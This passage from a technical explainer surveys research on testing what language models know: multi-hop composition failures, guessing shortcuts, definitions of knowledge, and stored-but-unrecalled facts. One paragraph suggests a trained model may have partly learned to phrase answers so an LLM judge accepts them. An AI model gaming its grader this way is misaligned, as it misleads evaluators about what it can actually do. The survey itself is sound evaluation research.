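| 2, 4, 6 and 8 facts, trained longer | 0.0% | 7.8% | 20.6% | 36.0% |

Failures fell sharply at the lengths used in training and much less at other lengths. The model's knowledge of the dates barely changed, so the drop did not come from learning new facts.

What the model learned from this training may not be a general skill at combining facts. The three sets of training questions contain 120, 210 and 300 items, exactly the number of benchmark questions at those lengths, and the paper describes no separate test questions. The model may therefore have seen the test questions during training. Questions of lengths it did not train on are a better test of general skill. On these, the first version of the training cut failures by 19 points for six facts and 7 points for eight.

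But memorized answers are unlikely to explain everything. When Yu and colleagues instead trained the model to imitate the right answers to the same two- and four-fact questions, its failure rate on the four-fact ones fell only to 63.8%. Training it to imitate worked-out reasoning raised the rate to 76.9%.

Grading could also explain some of the gain. In the comparison with a human grader, which included many difficult cases, the LLM judge accepted only 24% of the Qwen2.5 answers that the human accepted. Training rewarded answers that passed the same kind of match, so the model may partly have learned to phrase answers in a way the judge accepts.

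### Side-by-side facts and chains

A ranking question names every event, so the model can recall the dates in any order and then sort them. In the Bulgakov question, the model has to follow a chain, working out whose birth year it needs before it can recall the year.

Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, tested both kinds of task on much stronger models, which had to answer without writing anything first. One task was to recall two numbers, such as an element's atomic number and the age at which someone died, and add them. Claude Opus 4.5 got 85.7% of these sums right. A harder version asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals the sum, so the model had to use the sum to recall one more fact. Opus 4.5 got 7.3% of those right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro got 89.0% right on the first task and 36.0% on the harder version.

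The main part of the study used chained questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" Opus 4.5 answered 99.7% of the single hops correctly and, with thinking, 96.8% of the whole questions. Without thinking, it did worse than the older Opus 4, which answered 31% of two-hop questions and 7% of three-hop ones. Gemini 3 Pro did best, at 60% and 34%. GPT-4, from 2023, answered 9.7% and 3.9%.

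The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini are higher because Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. This padding gives a model more computation but no chance to write down an intermediate answer. Without it, Gemini scored 46% and 18%. Gemini's thinking cannot be switched off, so Greenblatt used a workaround. Greenblatt estimates a bit under a 10% chance that hidden thinking still seriously inflated Gemini's scores.

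Newer models can follow longer chains of facts. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani (2026) informally tried 24 prompts on two OpenAI models and estimates that GPT-6 Astra can handle about four or five hops without thinking, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One prompt starts from Belgrade's airport, which is named after an inventor. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and name the element with that atomic number. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra's accuracy fell to 70% and Sol's to zero. When it also described the Danube as the longest river through Einstein's birth city, Astra's accuracy fell to 20%.

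### Facts that a model has only seen on their own

One explanation for the gap is that the training text never combined certain facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, such as a birthday and a university, plus one friend and one enemy. A two-hop question might ask when someone's friend was born.

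With biographies alone, the models answered up to 97% of single-hop questions correctly and about 1% of two-hop questions. Models with 124 million and 774 million parameters did equally badly.

Karmim and colleagues then split the people into two groups. For one group they added training text that combined facts, and for the other they kept only the separate biographies. They fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions about some of the first group, then tested them on questions about everyone else.

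| Added text about the first group | Two-hop accuracy, first group | Two-hop accuracy, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences that name the friend | 2% | 2% |
| Sentences that leave the friend unnamed | 54% | 1% |
| Database-style triples that leave the friend unnamed | 71% | 1% |
| Sentences and triples of both kinds | 76% | 1% |

Two-hop accuracy for the second group stayed near 1% or 2% in every version of the experiment. Some of those scores are less informative because the extra text crowded out the biographies, and accuracy on single facts about the second group fell as low as 37%. But in one run with a Llama-style model, single-fact accuracy for that group was 99% and two-hop accuracy was still 1%. Learning to combine facts about some people evidently did not teach the models to combine facts about others. It also did not prepare them for longer chains, since three-hop accuracy stayed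 at 1% or 2% even for the first group.

Larger models show a related weakness. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts it had learned through fine-tuning.

It is less clear what this means for facts that models learn from ordinary text. Famous people appear in many sentences that combine facts about them, such as a sentence giving the birthplace of the author of *The Master and Margarita* without naming him. A minor novelist may appear only in a short biography. If the result carries over, composition failures should be more common for obscure subjects, even when the model passes every probe about them. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether related facts that only appear near each other in long documents would be enough.

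### Why the second hop fails inside the model

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one before. If the model answers without writing out its reasoning first, it has to find the bridge entity and then the final answer during this pass. Several studies suggest that it often finds the bridge entity but cannot use it to reach the answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer model on made-up symbolic facts. The training data included every fact on its own but only some in two-hop combinations. The trained model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in a combination during training, even if the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

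The model had usually identified the bridge by the fifth layer, and it went wrong after that. When a model answers a single-hop question, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on, so the upper layers never learn to look up that fact from a bridge. This would also explain why the second group in Karmim and colleagues' experiment did so badly, since nobody in that group served as a bridge during training.

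Timing also matters in larger models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) reports that the second hop reads the bridge within a range of middle layers, so the model can't use a bridge that becomes clear only later. The researchers took chains whose two hops the model already knew and rewrote the first fact in the weights to make the bridge readable in those layers. Accuracy rose from 75% to 89%, even though the edit added no new information. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text gave 57%.

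A model may also fail to treat the bridge as the same entity when it is the answer to one hop and the subject of the next. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) describes a simple remedy of adding training examples that map each bridge entity to itself. This allowed small models to answer two-hop questions they had previously failed. However, *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) notes that the work introducing the remedy attributes this improvement to a direct link from subject to answer, not to true two-step reasoning.

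Models don't always work through a question one hop at a time. In the four-hop questions that Llama 3-8B answered correctly, Liu and colleagues could often read the final answer from the model's internal state at an earlier layer than the first intermediate answer. They suggest that the model recalls many related facts at once and then selects among them. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that Llama 3 could give the birth year of a film's director with no detectable trace of the director.

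If models fail to combine facts because their upper layers cannot do what the lower ones do, running the same layers twice should help. When Zhang and colleagues tried this, their model answered all types of two-hop question well. Subramani suspects that a similar looped design explains GPT-6 Astra's long chains, but OpenAI attributes them to the model's greater intelligence.

### What to record when every probe passes

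If a model answers a question wrong but fails none of the probes, the tester should not record a missing fact. Recording one in each such case would have produced 1,294 false gaps for Llama 3-8B on MQuAKE.

A wrong answer to the whole question should not automatically be labeled a composition failure. The examples from Yu and colleagues show that a faulty question or answer key can easily look like one, so those are the first things to check. The next step is to reword the whole question and ask it again. Yu and colleagues put 122 questions to Qwen2.5 in three prompt formats. The model knew all the facts, but it gave the same answer in all three formats for only 24 questions.

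After that, the tester can allow the model to think. If it answers correctly, and its thinking names Bulgakov before it gives 1891, the model knew the facts but needed to think to combine them. If the model was already thinking when it made the error, a composition failure is less likely, at least for a strong model on a short chain. Opus 4.5's score with thinking was only about three points below its score on single hops. If none of these checks explains the error, it is best to record it as unexplained and keep the wrong answer, because an answer such as "Denmark" may still show where in the chain the model stopped.

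## When a right answer does not show knowledge

A composition failure occurs when a model knows each fact but fails to combine them. If the model passed one of the probes by guessing, an apparent composition failure may be a missing fact. A model can also answer a whole question correctly without knowing the facts it was meant to need, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model knows them.

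| How the model gets it right | Example | Chance of success by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the commonest answer | On which continent is Burkina Faso? "Africa" | 28% for a random country, since 54 of the UN's 193 members are in Africa |
| Reads a clue in the name | What was Jean Marais's native language? "French", because Jean is a French name | Depends on the name |
| Has seen the first and last entities together | Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? "The United States", because she is American | 13% for always giving this answer, since the US hosted 4 of the 30 Games up to 2024 |
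| Chooses among options | Any question with four options | 25%, or more if the wrong options are weak |
| Takes another valid route | On which continent is the country whose capital is Ouagadougou? The model knows that the city is African but not which country it is in | Not a guess |

### Common answers, names and options

LAMA, the fill-in-the-blank test from 2019, rewarded guessing because a few answers came up very often. Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, calculated that always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22% on average. BERT-large scored 30%. They then built a test with the same 41 relations where each relation's answers came up equally often. Always giving the same answer for each relation would score under 2% on this test, and BERT-large's score fell to 16%.

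Some badly worded prompts score higher than good ones. When asked where a person worked, BERT answered correctly 40% of the time with the prompt "x was born in y" and only 11% of the time with "x used to work in y". Cao and colleagues conclude that the better-scoring prompts did better because they steered BERT towards answers that were common in the test.

Names also helped BERT guess right answers. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019) report in *E-BERT* that the smaller version of BERT correctly gave French as the language of the actor Jean Marais. But it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name, and Albanian for Orane Demazis, another French speaker.

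Poerner and colleagues removed the LAMA questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as which company makes the Apple Watch. They then removed questions about people whose names BERT associated with the right answer. BERT's score fell from 29.2% to 22.3% after the first step and to 20.2% after the second, so most of the drop came from questions that contained their own answers.

Current models have far more factual knowledge than BERT did and need such clues less often. But a clue still helps a model that lacks the fact, and a gap test has to detect such cases.

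Multiple-choice options can reveal the answer too. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question. It scored 39% on MMLU (chance is 25%), 41% on MMLU-Pro (chance is 10%) and 83% on a version of TruthfulQA with two options per question.

These figures measure how much the options reveal about the right answer, not how much ordinary models use that information. Before the training, the same model scored 23% on MMLU-Pro when it saw only the options. Asking a model to write its own answer, without showing it any options, avoids the problem.

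### Guesses that survive rewording

Repeating a question exposes a guess only if the guess varies. Suppose a model knows roughly when Bulgakov lived and, each time it is asked for his birth year, picks a year at random from 1880 to 1899. Each try has a 5% chance of giving the correct year, 1891, and the chance of getting at least five of eight tries right is about 1 in 65,000. If the model instead picks one of those years at random and gives it every time, it has a 5% chance of getting all eight right.

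Rewording a question does not expose a consistent guess either. A model that associates Swedish-sounding names with Sweden will answer that Astrid Lindgren came from Sweden, however the question is worded. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, tested this by putting invented names into sentence templates. They collected predictions that ranked in a model's top three for at least five wordings and that they could trace to a clue in the name or the sentence. Meta's Llama 2 13B produced 9,224 such predictions, none of which can be remembered facts because the subjects do not exist.

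Saynova and colleagues also examined 1,209 facts that earlier researchers had treated as known to GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019, because it completed them correctly. They judged that 510 of the answers (42%) probably relied on such clues.

### The 2020 study of sub-questions

Besides DecompRC, Tang and colleagues tested two other document-reading systems, DFGN and CogQA. The table shows how often each system got a sub-question wrong when it answered the whole question correctly.

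| System | At least one sub-answer wrong, exact match | At least one sub-answer wrong, lenient match | Only the first sub-answer wrong, lenient match |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFGN | 60% | 49% | 23% |
| DecompRC | 50% | 38% | 22% |
| CogQA | 50% | 39% | 25% |

The first column is too high because exact matching rejects "1986 to 2013" when the reference is "from 1986 to 2013". The last column is the clearest evidence of shortcuts. The second sub-question has the same answer as the whole question, so a system that gets only the whole question right may just be sensitive to wording.

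Tang and colleagues attribute this to local pattern matching, as in the Guns N' Roses example. A closed-book model is given no paragraph to search, so its shortcuts must come from its training.

### Two-hop questions without shortcuts

A model could use a shortcut of this kind to answer the Bulgakov question. Many texts mention *The Master and Margarita*, its author and the year 1891 within a few lines of each other, so a model may have linked the title directly to the year. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (2022) found that statistics of the training text influence which facts a model produces. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes work that found such direct links inside models. These links can cause attempts to edit a model's knowledge to fail, presumably because changing one hop leaves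 the link between the first and last entities in place.

*Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024; final version 2025) introduced SOCRATES, a benchmark that tries to exclude these cases. It leaves out questions whose first and last entities might have appeared together in training text. Because most developers keep their training text private, the researchers searched public text collections, which can miss some of these pairs. They also removed questions that a model might guess, such as those it answers correctly even when part of the question is missing.

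That left 7,232 questions, which the researchers put to 41 models without letting them write out their reasoning first. They scored each model only on questions for which it had learned both facts. When the bridge entity was a country, the best models answered about 80% correctly. When it was a year, as in the question about Johansson and the Olympics, they answered about 6% correctly.

Scores were about three times as high when tests allowed shortcuts, and 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset could be answered using shortcuts. Much of the success in earlier tests may therefore have had little to do with combining facts.

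The gap between countries and years may exist because countries serve as bridges more often in ordinary text. Sentences about the capital or currency of someone's home country are common, but few sentences go from a person's birth year to something else that happened that year. This would fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that their model could use a second hop only if it had appeared in combinations during training.

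Newer studies use similar precautions. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) ask each two-hop question along with two damaged versions, one without the first entity and one without the first relation. For "What is the capital of Rod Laver's country?", the damaged versions might be "What is the capital of the country?" and "What is the capital of Rod Laver?" They keep a question only if the model answers both hops correctly and both damaged versions wrongly. On the remaining English questions, Llama 3.1 70B answered 3,538 of 10,059 (35%) correctly and Qwen 2.5 72B answered 1,700 of 4,101 (41%).

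This filter probably also removes some correct answers that do reflect knowledge. If a model interprets "the capital of Rod Laver" as a clumsy way to ask for the capital of his country and answers "Canberra", it has arguably used the fact that Laver is Australian.

Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* instead uses questions that join unrelated facts. For example, Tesla died at 86 and element 86 is radon, but few texts are likely to mention the two together. Each type of question also has so many possible answers that always giving the most common one would score under 5%. Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of the two-hop questions correctly, a score that is hard to explain by guessing. The bridges are mostly numbers, like the years that 2024 models struggled with. The two tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but newer models seem much better at handling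 such bridges.

Greenblatt also avoided phrases such as "the 17th US president". Texts use this phrase so often for Andrew Johnson that a model may treat it as another name for him, which leaves only one real hop. A model may also treat "the author of *The Master and Margarita*" as another name for Bulgakov.

Invented facts rule out shortcuts more completely. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* reports that models that fail to combine two invented facts can succeed when one fact is invented and the other is real. For example, a researcher could train a model on the statement that an invented person's favourite novelist is Bulgakov, then ask when that person's favourite novelist was born. No text links the invented person to 1891, the year Bulgakov was born, so a model that answers correctly has either guessed or combined the invented fact with Bulgakov's birth year.

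### What "know" can mean

Whether a right answer shows knowledge also depends on the definition of knowledge. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, applied five definitions from epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, to language models. Probes can test at least four different meanings of the word:

| What "know" requires | How to test it | For Bulgakov's birth year, the model |
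|---|---|---|
| One right answer | One question or sentence to complete | says 1891 |
| Reliable right answers | Several wordings, each asked several times | says 1891 nearly every time |
| Right answers about what follows from the fact | Questions about consequences | says that he turned 26 in 1917 |
| A justified true belief | A request for reasons, or a search for the training text behind the answer | has a sound basis for saying 1891 |

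LAMA tests the first meaning. Calderon and colleagues test the second and add questions in the reverse direction. Fierro and colleagues say that most probing research loosely treats knowledge as true belief. They use the version of this idea from the philosopher Crispin Sartwell, who holds that no belief exists in isolation. They therefore set three conditions for believing a fact: the model is confident of the fact, is confident of everything that follows from it, and believes nothing that contradicts it. A single fill-in-the-blank sentence tests only the first condition.

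In a test of these definitions, Llama-3-8B said that platypuses are mammals, have fur and lay eggs. It also said that mammals do not lay eggs, which contradicts its other answers, so by the three conditions it does not know that platypuses are mammals. It does know this by a more pragmatic definition, based on J. L. Austin's work, which requires only that the relevant consequences are probably right. The three conditions seem harsh here, since many people who know that platypuses are mammals would also say that mammals don't lay eggs, meaning mammals in general.

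When Fierro and colleagues asked the same model to explain step by step, it also gave correct reasons, and they counted this as a justified true belief. They note that someone has to verify the reasoning first. Even then, the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer.

Justification also doesn't rule out luck. In a standard counterexample, a man sees a dog in a field, takes it for a sheep, and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. There happens to be a sheep there, hidden from view. His belief is true and he has a reason for it, yet few philosophers would say that he knows. A model that attributes *The Master and Margarita* to Ilya Ehrenburg is in a similar position when it correctly answers that the author was born in 1891, because the reason it would give for the year is wrong.

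Some philosophers therefore count a true belief as knowledge only if the person aimed at the truth and reached it because of that aim, not by accident. Fierro and colleagues surveyed 105 people, mostly philosophers and computer scientists. 62% of the philosophers and 57% of the computer scientists agreed with this definition, but it is the hardest to test. Fierro and colleagues regard filters that remove guessable questions as a step towards testing it, but think a full test would need a way to tell recall from guessing inside the model.

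The respondents disagreed more about whether the language models of 2024 knew anything. Among the computer scientists, 34% said yes and 31% said no, while 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no. A tester can leave this question open and report which test the model passed, such as "gave the right year for four wordings of the question", instead of writing that it knows the year.

### Controls against lucky answers

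**The tester can remove or replace the name.** Cao and colleagues hid the subject and compared BERT's predictions with and without it. In more than half of the relations, the two sets were strongly correlated. For the Bulgakov probe, the tester can ask "In what year was the Russian novelist born?" and tell the model to guess. If it often says 1891 anyway, a right answer to the real probe is weak evidence that it knows Bulgakov's birth year. The tester can also substitute invented Russian names, which keeps any clue in how a name sounds. For the whole question, the tester can leave out the title or the words "the author of", as Kim and colleagues do with their damaged versions.

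**Compare the score with the guess rate.** Let $a$ be the share of questions that a model answers correctly and $g$ the share it would get right by guessing. If it always answers correctly when it knows the fact and otherwise guesses, the share it knows is

$$k = \frac{a - g}{1 - g}.$$

The two-hop test in *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gives a model three people's birth years and three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, then asks for a birth year. There are three possible answers, so guessing scores 33.3%. Among models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens (pieces of text), none reliably beat that. Some of the largest reached about 50%, but most of their advantage disappeared when the prompt also contained 500 tokens of background text. By the formula, a score of 50% means the model could work out only 25% of the answers.

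For a single fact, the guess rate determines how much a right answer is worth. If the tester thought beforehand that the model had a probability $p$ of knowing the fact, the probability after a right answer is

$$P(\text{knows} \mid \text{right}) = \frac{p}{p + (1 - p)\,g},$$

again assuming that a model that knows the fact always gets it right. Starting from 50%, a right answer about a country's continent raises the probability to 78% if the model would otherwise say "Africa" 28% of the time by habit. A right answer about Bulgakov's birth year raises it to 95% if the model would otherwise choose among twenty years.

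**Follow-up questions can test a consequence of the fact.** "How old did Bulgakov turn in 1917?" is a good one, because a model that has confused him with Pasternak will probably say 27 instead of 26. "Was Bulgakov younger than Pasternak?" is weaker, since a guess is right half the time. A model with a stable wrong belief will answer all such questions consistently, so they are useful only alongside the original probe. The model should also be allowed to reason before answering, because otherwise it may know the birth year and still get the age wrong, which would be a composition failure.

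**Asking the question in reverse** can remove a clue. A French-sounding name suggests that its owner speaks French, but "French" alone doesn't identify Jean Marais. The reverse question can also contain clues. A model that knows only that the Boardwalk was a club in Manchester might guess that Oasis played its first gig there because Oasis is a famous Manchester band. Right answers in both directions are stronger evidence of knowledge than a right answer in one. A wrong reverse answer proves little, because models often fail to produce a fact in reverse even when they can recognize it among options.

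Results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that few lucky guesses pass strict tests. They chose facts that are hard to guess, and in fewer than 0.5% of cases, a model passed all four questions without thinking despite failing the test of whether it had stored the fact. The true rate of lucky passes may be somewhat higher, because the storage test shows the model the original passage up to the missing answer, about 116 words on average. A model that can guess the answer from the questions may also guess it from the passage, and so pass the storage test without having stored the fact.

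## When a wrong answer does not show that the fact is absent

A failed probe can mislead as easily as a passed one. Even if a model gives the wrong year for Bulgakov's birth in every wording tested and on nearly every try, and the grading is sound, the year may still be stored in its weights in a way that the probe does not reach. In the most detailed study of this problem so far, strong models usually failed for this reason.

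### Testing whether a model has stored a fact

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Calderon and colleagues built a benchmark called WikiProfile. They sampled 10,000 Wikipedia pages, had a language model pick out facts that looked hard to guess and unlikely to change, and kept 2,150 after filtering. Each fact comes with ten tasks. Two test whether the model has stored the fact, four are closed-book questions, and four are multiple-choice versions of those questions. They ran every task eight times on each of 13 models, both with and without thinking, producing about 4.5 million answers.

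The storage test shows the model the Wikipedia page from its beginning up to the point where the answer would appear. In one task the model continues the text. In the other, a question replaces the unfinished last sentence. The idea is that if a model learned a fact from a page like this, the page is the best reminder it can get. If $\mathcal{E}_f$ is the pair of tasks for a fact $f$, the model encodes the fact when

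$$g(q) > \tau \quad \text{for at least one } q \in \mathcal{E}_f,$$

where $g$ and $\tau$ are the same grade and threshold as for ordinary probes. Thinking is off during this test.

A fact counts as known only if the model passes all four closed-book questions about it, two in each direction. Combining the two tests gives five profiles. The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for three of the models.

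| Profile | Encoded | Passes all four questions | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | yes | without thinking | 61.6 | 72.2 | 36.2 |
| Recall with thinking | yes | only with thinking | 21.5 | 14.9 | 8.6 |
| Recall failure | yes | never | 12.2 | 10.9 | 31.6 |
| Inference without encoding | no | only with thinking | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Encoding failure | no | never | 4.0 | 1.6 | 23.1 |

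GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 98%. But without thinking, GPT-5 failed to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and it failed to recall 12% even with thinking. For Gemini-3-Pro, the figures were 26% and 11%.

A newer model does not always encode or recall more facts. GPT-5.2 encoded 92% of the facts and recalled 57% of them directly, slightly less than GPT-5 on both counts.

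### How many failed probes were missing facts

The useful number for a tester is the share of failures in which the fact was really absent. The tester can calculate it from the table by adding up the profiles of all the facts that a model could not recall directly.

| Percentage of all facts | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | 4.0 + 0.8 = 4.8 | 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9 | 23.1 + 0.5 = 23.6 |
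| Encoded, but not recalled directly | 21.5 + 12.2 = 33.7 | 14.9 + 10.9 = 25.8 | 8.6 + 31.6 = 40.2 |
| Total not recalled directly | 38.5 | 27.7 | 63.8 |
| Not encoded, as a share of that total | **12%** | **7%** | **37%** |

When GPT-5 failed this test on a fact, it had still stored the fact in about seven out of eight cases. Thinking removes many of the recall failures, so missing facts make up a larger share of the failures that remain. With thinking, that share was 25% for GPT-5, 13% for Gemini-3-Pro and 42% for Gemma3-27B.

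Calderon and colleagues conclude that making a model larger improves what it stores more than what it can access. They base this on Google's Gemma 3 family, where encoding failures fell from 85% of facts at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But a model can only fail to recall facts it has stored, so recall failures had more room to grow as the models stored more. Among the facts each model had encoded, the share it recalled directly rose from 6% in the smallest Gemma to 24%, 37% and finally 47% in the largest, so the larger models were much better at both storing facts and accessing them.

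### How much of the gap comes from the definitions

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes all four questions. This produces a gap even when the model finds every task equally hard. If the model passes each task with probability $p$, and the results are independent,

$$P(\text{encoded}) = 1 - (1-p)^2, \qquad P(\text{known}) = p^4.$$

The questions are no harder than the passages for this invented model. At $p = 0.8$, it encodes 96% of the facts and knows 41%. At $p = 0.89$, it encodes 99% and knows 63%, which is close to what GPT-5 scored.

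The formula overstates the effect because all six tasks concern the same fact, so their results are not independent. The two rules also have decent reasons behind them. For example, a passage often has several true continuations. Still, the headline gap of 34 points is partly due to how strict each test is.

Considering each question direction separately removes much of the problem. Among the facts that GPT-5 encoded, it passed both wordings of the direct question for 83% and both wordings of the reverse question for 74%. In 52% of the cases where it failed to recall an encoded fact, it failed only on reverse questions, which a tester checking a chain would usually not ask.

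The 83% figure still counts only cases where the model passes on both wordings. If the two wordings are equally hard, the pass rate for either one is between 83%, if the model always fails on both together, and about 91%, if it never does. We can use this range to redo the calculation for a single direct question, assuming that a model always fails on facts it has not encoded.

| | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro | Gemma3-27B |
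|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 95.3% | 98.1% | 76.4% |
| Encoded facts that fail one direct question | 9–17% | 7–13% | 14–27% |
| Missing facts as a share of all failures | 22–37% | 13–23% | 53–69% |

For the two strongest models in the study, most failures still concern facts they had stored. For Gemma3-27B, a mid-sized open model, most failures on direct questions instead come from missing facts. The claim that recall is the bottleneck therefore holds for the two strongest models under either test, but it holds for Gemma3-27B only if the reverse questions are counted.

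The result depends much less on the threshold. When Calderon and colleagues required every gradable answer to be right in the storage test as well as in the questions, GPT-5's encoding failures rose only from 4.0% to 7.9%.

Bad questions also cause some apparent recall failures. The passage in the storage test makes clear what the question is about, so a model can pass that test and then fail on a vague question about the same fact. One reverse question asks whose activities COINTELPRO, an FBI program, tried to subvert by placing an operative "in the local Panthers organization". The reference answer is Fred Hampton, who led the Black Panthers in Illinois, but the question names no place. GPT-5-mini answered "The Black Panther Party", which is weak evidence that it could not recall the fact. Calderon and colleagues checked 50 facts on which three of four strong models had failed and found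 errors in three, so such questions probably explain only a small part of the gap.

### Whether the passage gives the answer away

Models may also pass the storage test by guessing from clues in the passage, as mentioned in the previous section.

One fact in the benchmark is that the fossil "Apex" went on loan to the American Museum of Natural History in December 2024. A model that had never read about the loan might well name that museum if it had just read most of a page about a famous American dinosaur fossil. Calderon and colleagues used a language model to remove guessable facts, but such a filter will miss some.

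The correction for guessing from the previous section gives an idea of how much this matters. Suppose that a model can guess half of the facts it lacks once it has read the passage. GPT-5 passed the storage test for 95.3% of the facts, so it would really have stored

$$\frac{0.953 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} \approx 91\%.$$

Missing facts would then make up about a quarter of the facts it could not recall directly, instead of 12%. Gemma3-27B would have stored only 53%, and missing facts would make up 74% of its failures instead of 37%.

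A guess rate of one half is probably too pessimistic. The smallest Gemma model passed the storage test for only 14% of the facts, including any it had actually stored. Larger models are better guessers, though, and these results don't show how often they guess correctly. A cleaner control would run the same test on facts from after a model's training data ends, where every right answer has to be a guess or an inference.

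So the finding for GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro holds even if the rate of guessing is high, because few facts fail the storage test in those models. A high rate of guessing would overturn the finding for weaker models.

### Rare facts, reverse questions and multiple choice

Recall failures are more common for rare facts than for popular ones. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least visited fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Among the facts it encoded, direct recall was 21 points lower for the rare ones.

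Researchers had usually thought that models did poorly on rare facts because they lacked the capacity to store them. That still explains much of the problem in small models such as Gemma3-4B, where the gap in encoding between common and rare facts is much wider. In the strongest models, a wrong answer about a minor novelist is more likely to mean that the model has stored the fact but can't recall it.

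The table shows the share of encoded facts that two models recalled. In the rows for rare and popular facts, a fact counts as recalled only if the model answered all four questions correctly. In the other two rows, the model had to answer both wordings in one direction correctly.

| | GPT-5, without thinking | GPT-5, with or without | Gemma3-27B, without thinking | Gemma3-27B, with or without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
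| Rare facts | 53% | 79% | 33% | 42% |
| Popular facts | 78% | 94% | 57% | 69% |
| Direct questions | 83% | 95% | 73% | 82% |
| Reverse questions | 74% | 93% | 63% | 73% |

The difference between the last two rows is a mild form of the *reversal curse*. Berglund and colleagues (2024) gave this name to their finding that models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often cannot answer a question that starts from B. A model can store the fact that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk and still fail to answer correctly when asked which famous band played its first gig there. Of the 13 models, only Gemini-2.5-Flash did about equally well in both directions.

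The encoding tasks ask for the same answer as the direct questions, which could bias this comparison in favour of direct questions. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison without limiting it to encoded facts, and reverse questions were still harder.

When the models could pick from four options, they no longer did worse on reverse questions. Nine did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models have the association in both directions but fail to recall it in one.

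The multiple-choice results are good evidence that the fact is stored, but they don't show that the model has a link from the Boardwalk back to the band. Once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can start from the name and check whether it leads to the Boardwalk, which needs only the direct association from the band to the Boardwalk.

Both hops of the Bulgakov question follow the order in which texts usually state the facts, because texts about the novel name its author and texts about Bulgakov give his birth year.

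### Why thinking helps a model recall a single fact

Although a single fact has no steps to work through, thinking recovered 64% of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded but could not recall directly, compared with only 17% of those it had not encoded. The figures were 58% and 16% for Gemini-3-Pro, and 21% and 2% for Gemma3-27B, which had no special training in thinking.

Calderon and colleagues consider it most likely that thinking helps the model find facts it has stored. For models trained to think, they reject the explanation that thinking makes answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck, because these models' answers to the same question became more consistently right. It also seems less likely that the model infers the answer from other facts, because inference should also help with facts the model has not encoded, and thinking rarely helped with those. However,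 a model that lacks one fact about a subject may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on two sets of mostly single-hop questions. Thinking helped all three models, but no more on questions labelled as needing several steps or reasoning than on simple ones, which suggests that the benefit came from better recall.

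Gekhman and colleagues' main measure counts a question as answered if any of up to 100 tries is right. A model guessing at random from a range of 20 years would include the right year among its 100 tries more than 99% of the time. In one of their two sets, they limited the risk of lucky guesses by choosing types of fact with many possible answers, such as authors and record labels.

One experiment replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. This text contains no information, but accuracy on a single try rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. Real thinking reached 27.9% and 56.9%. Writing the sentence once helped less, so the model seems to benefit from the extra computation that comes with longer text. On the first set, results improved up to about 2,000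 tokens of filler and then declined.

For example, with thinking off, the model gave 2019 as the year the chemist Mary Engle Pennington entered the National Inventors Hall of Fame. It gave the correct year, 2018, both after real thinking and after the long filler. A tester who ran the probe only once, with thinking off, would have recorded the fact as missing.

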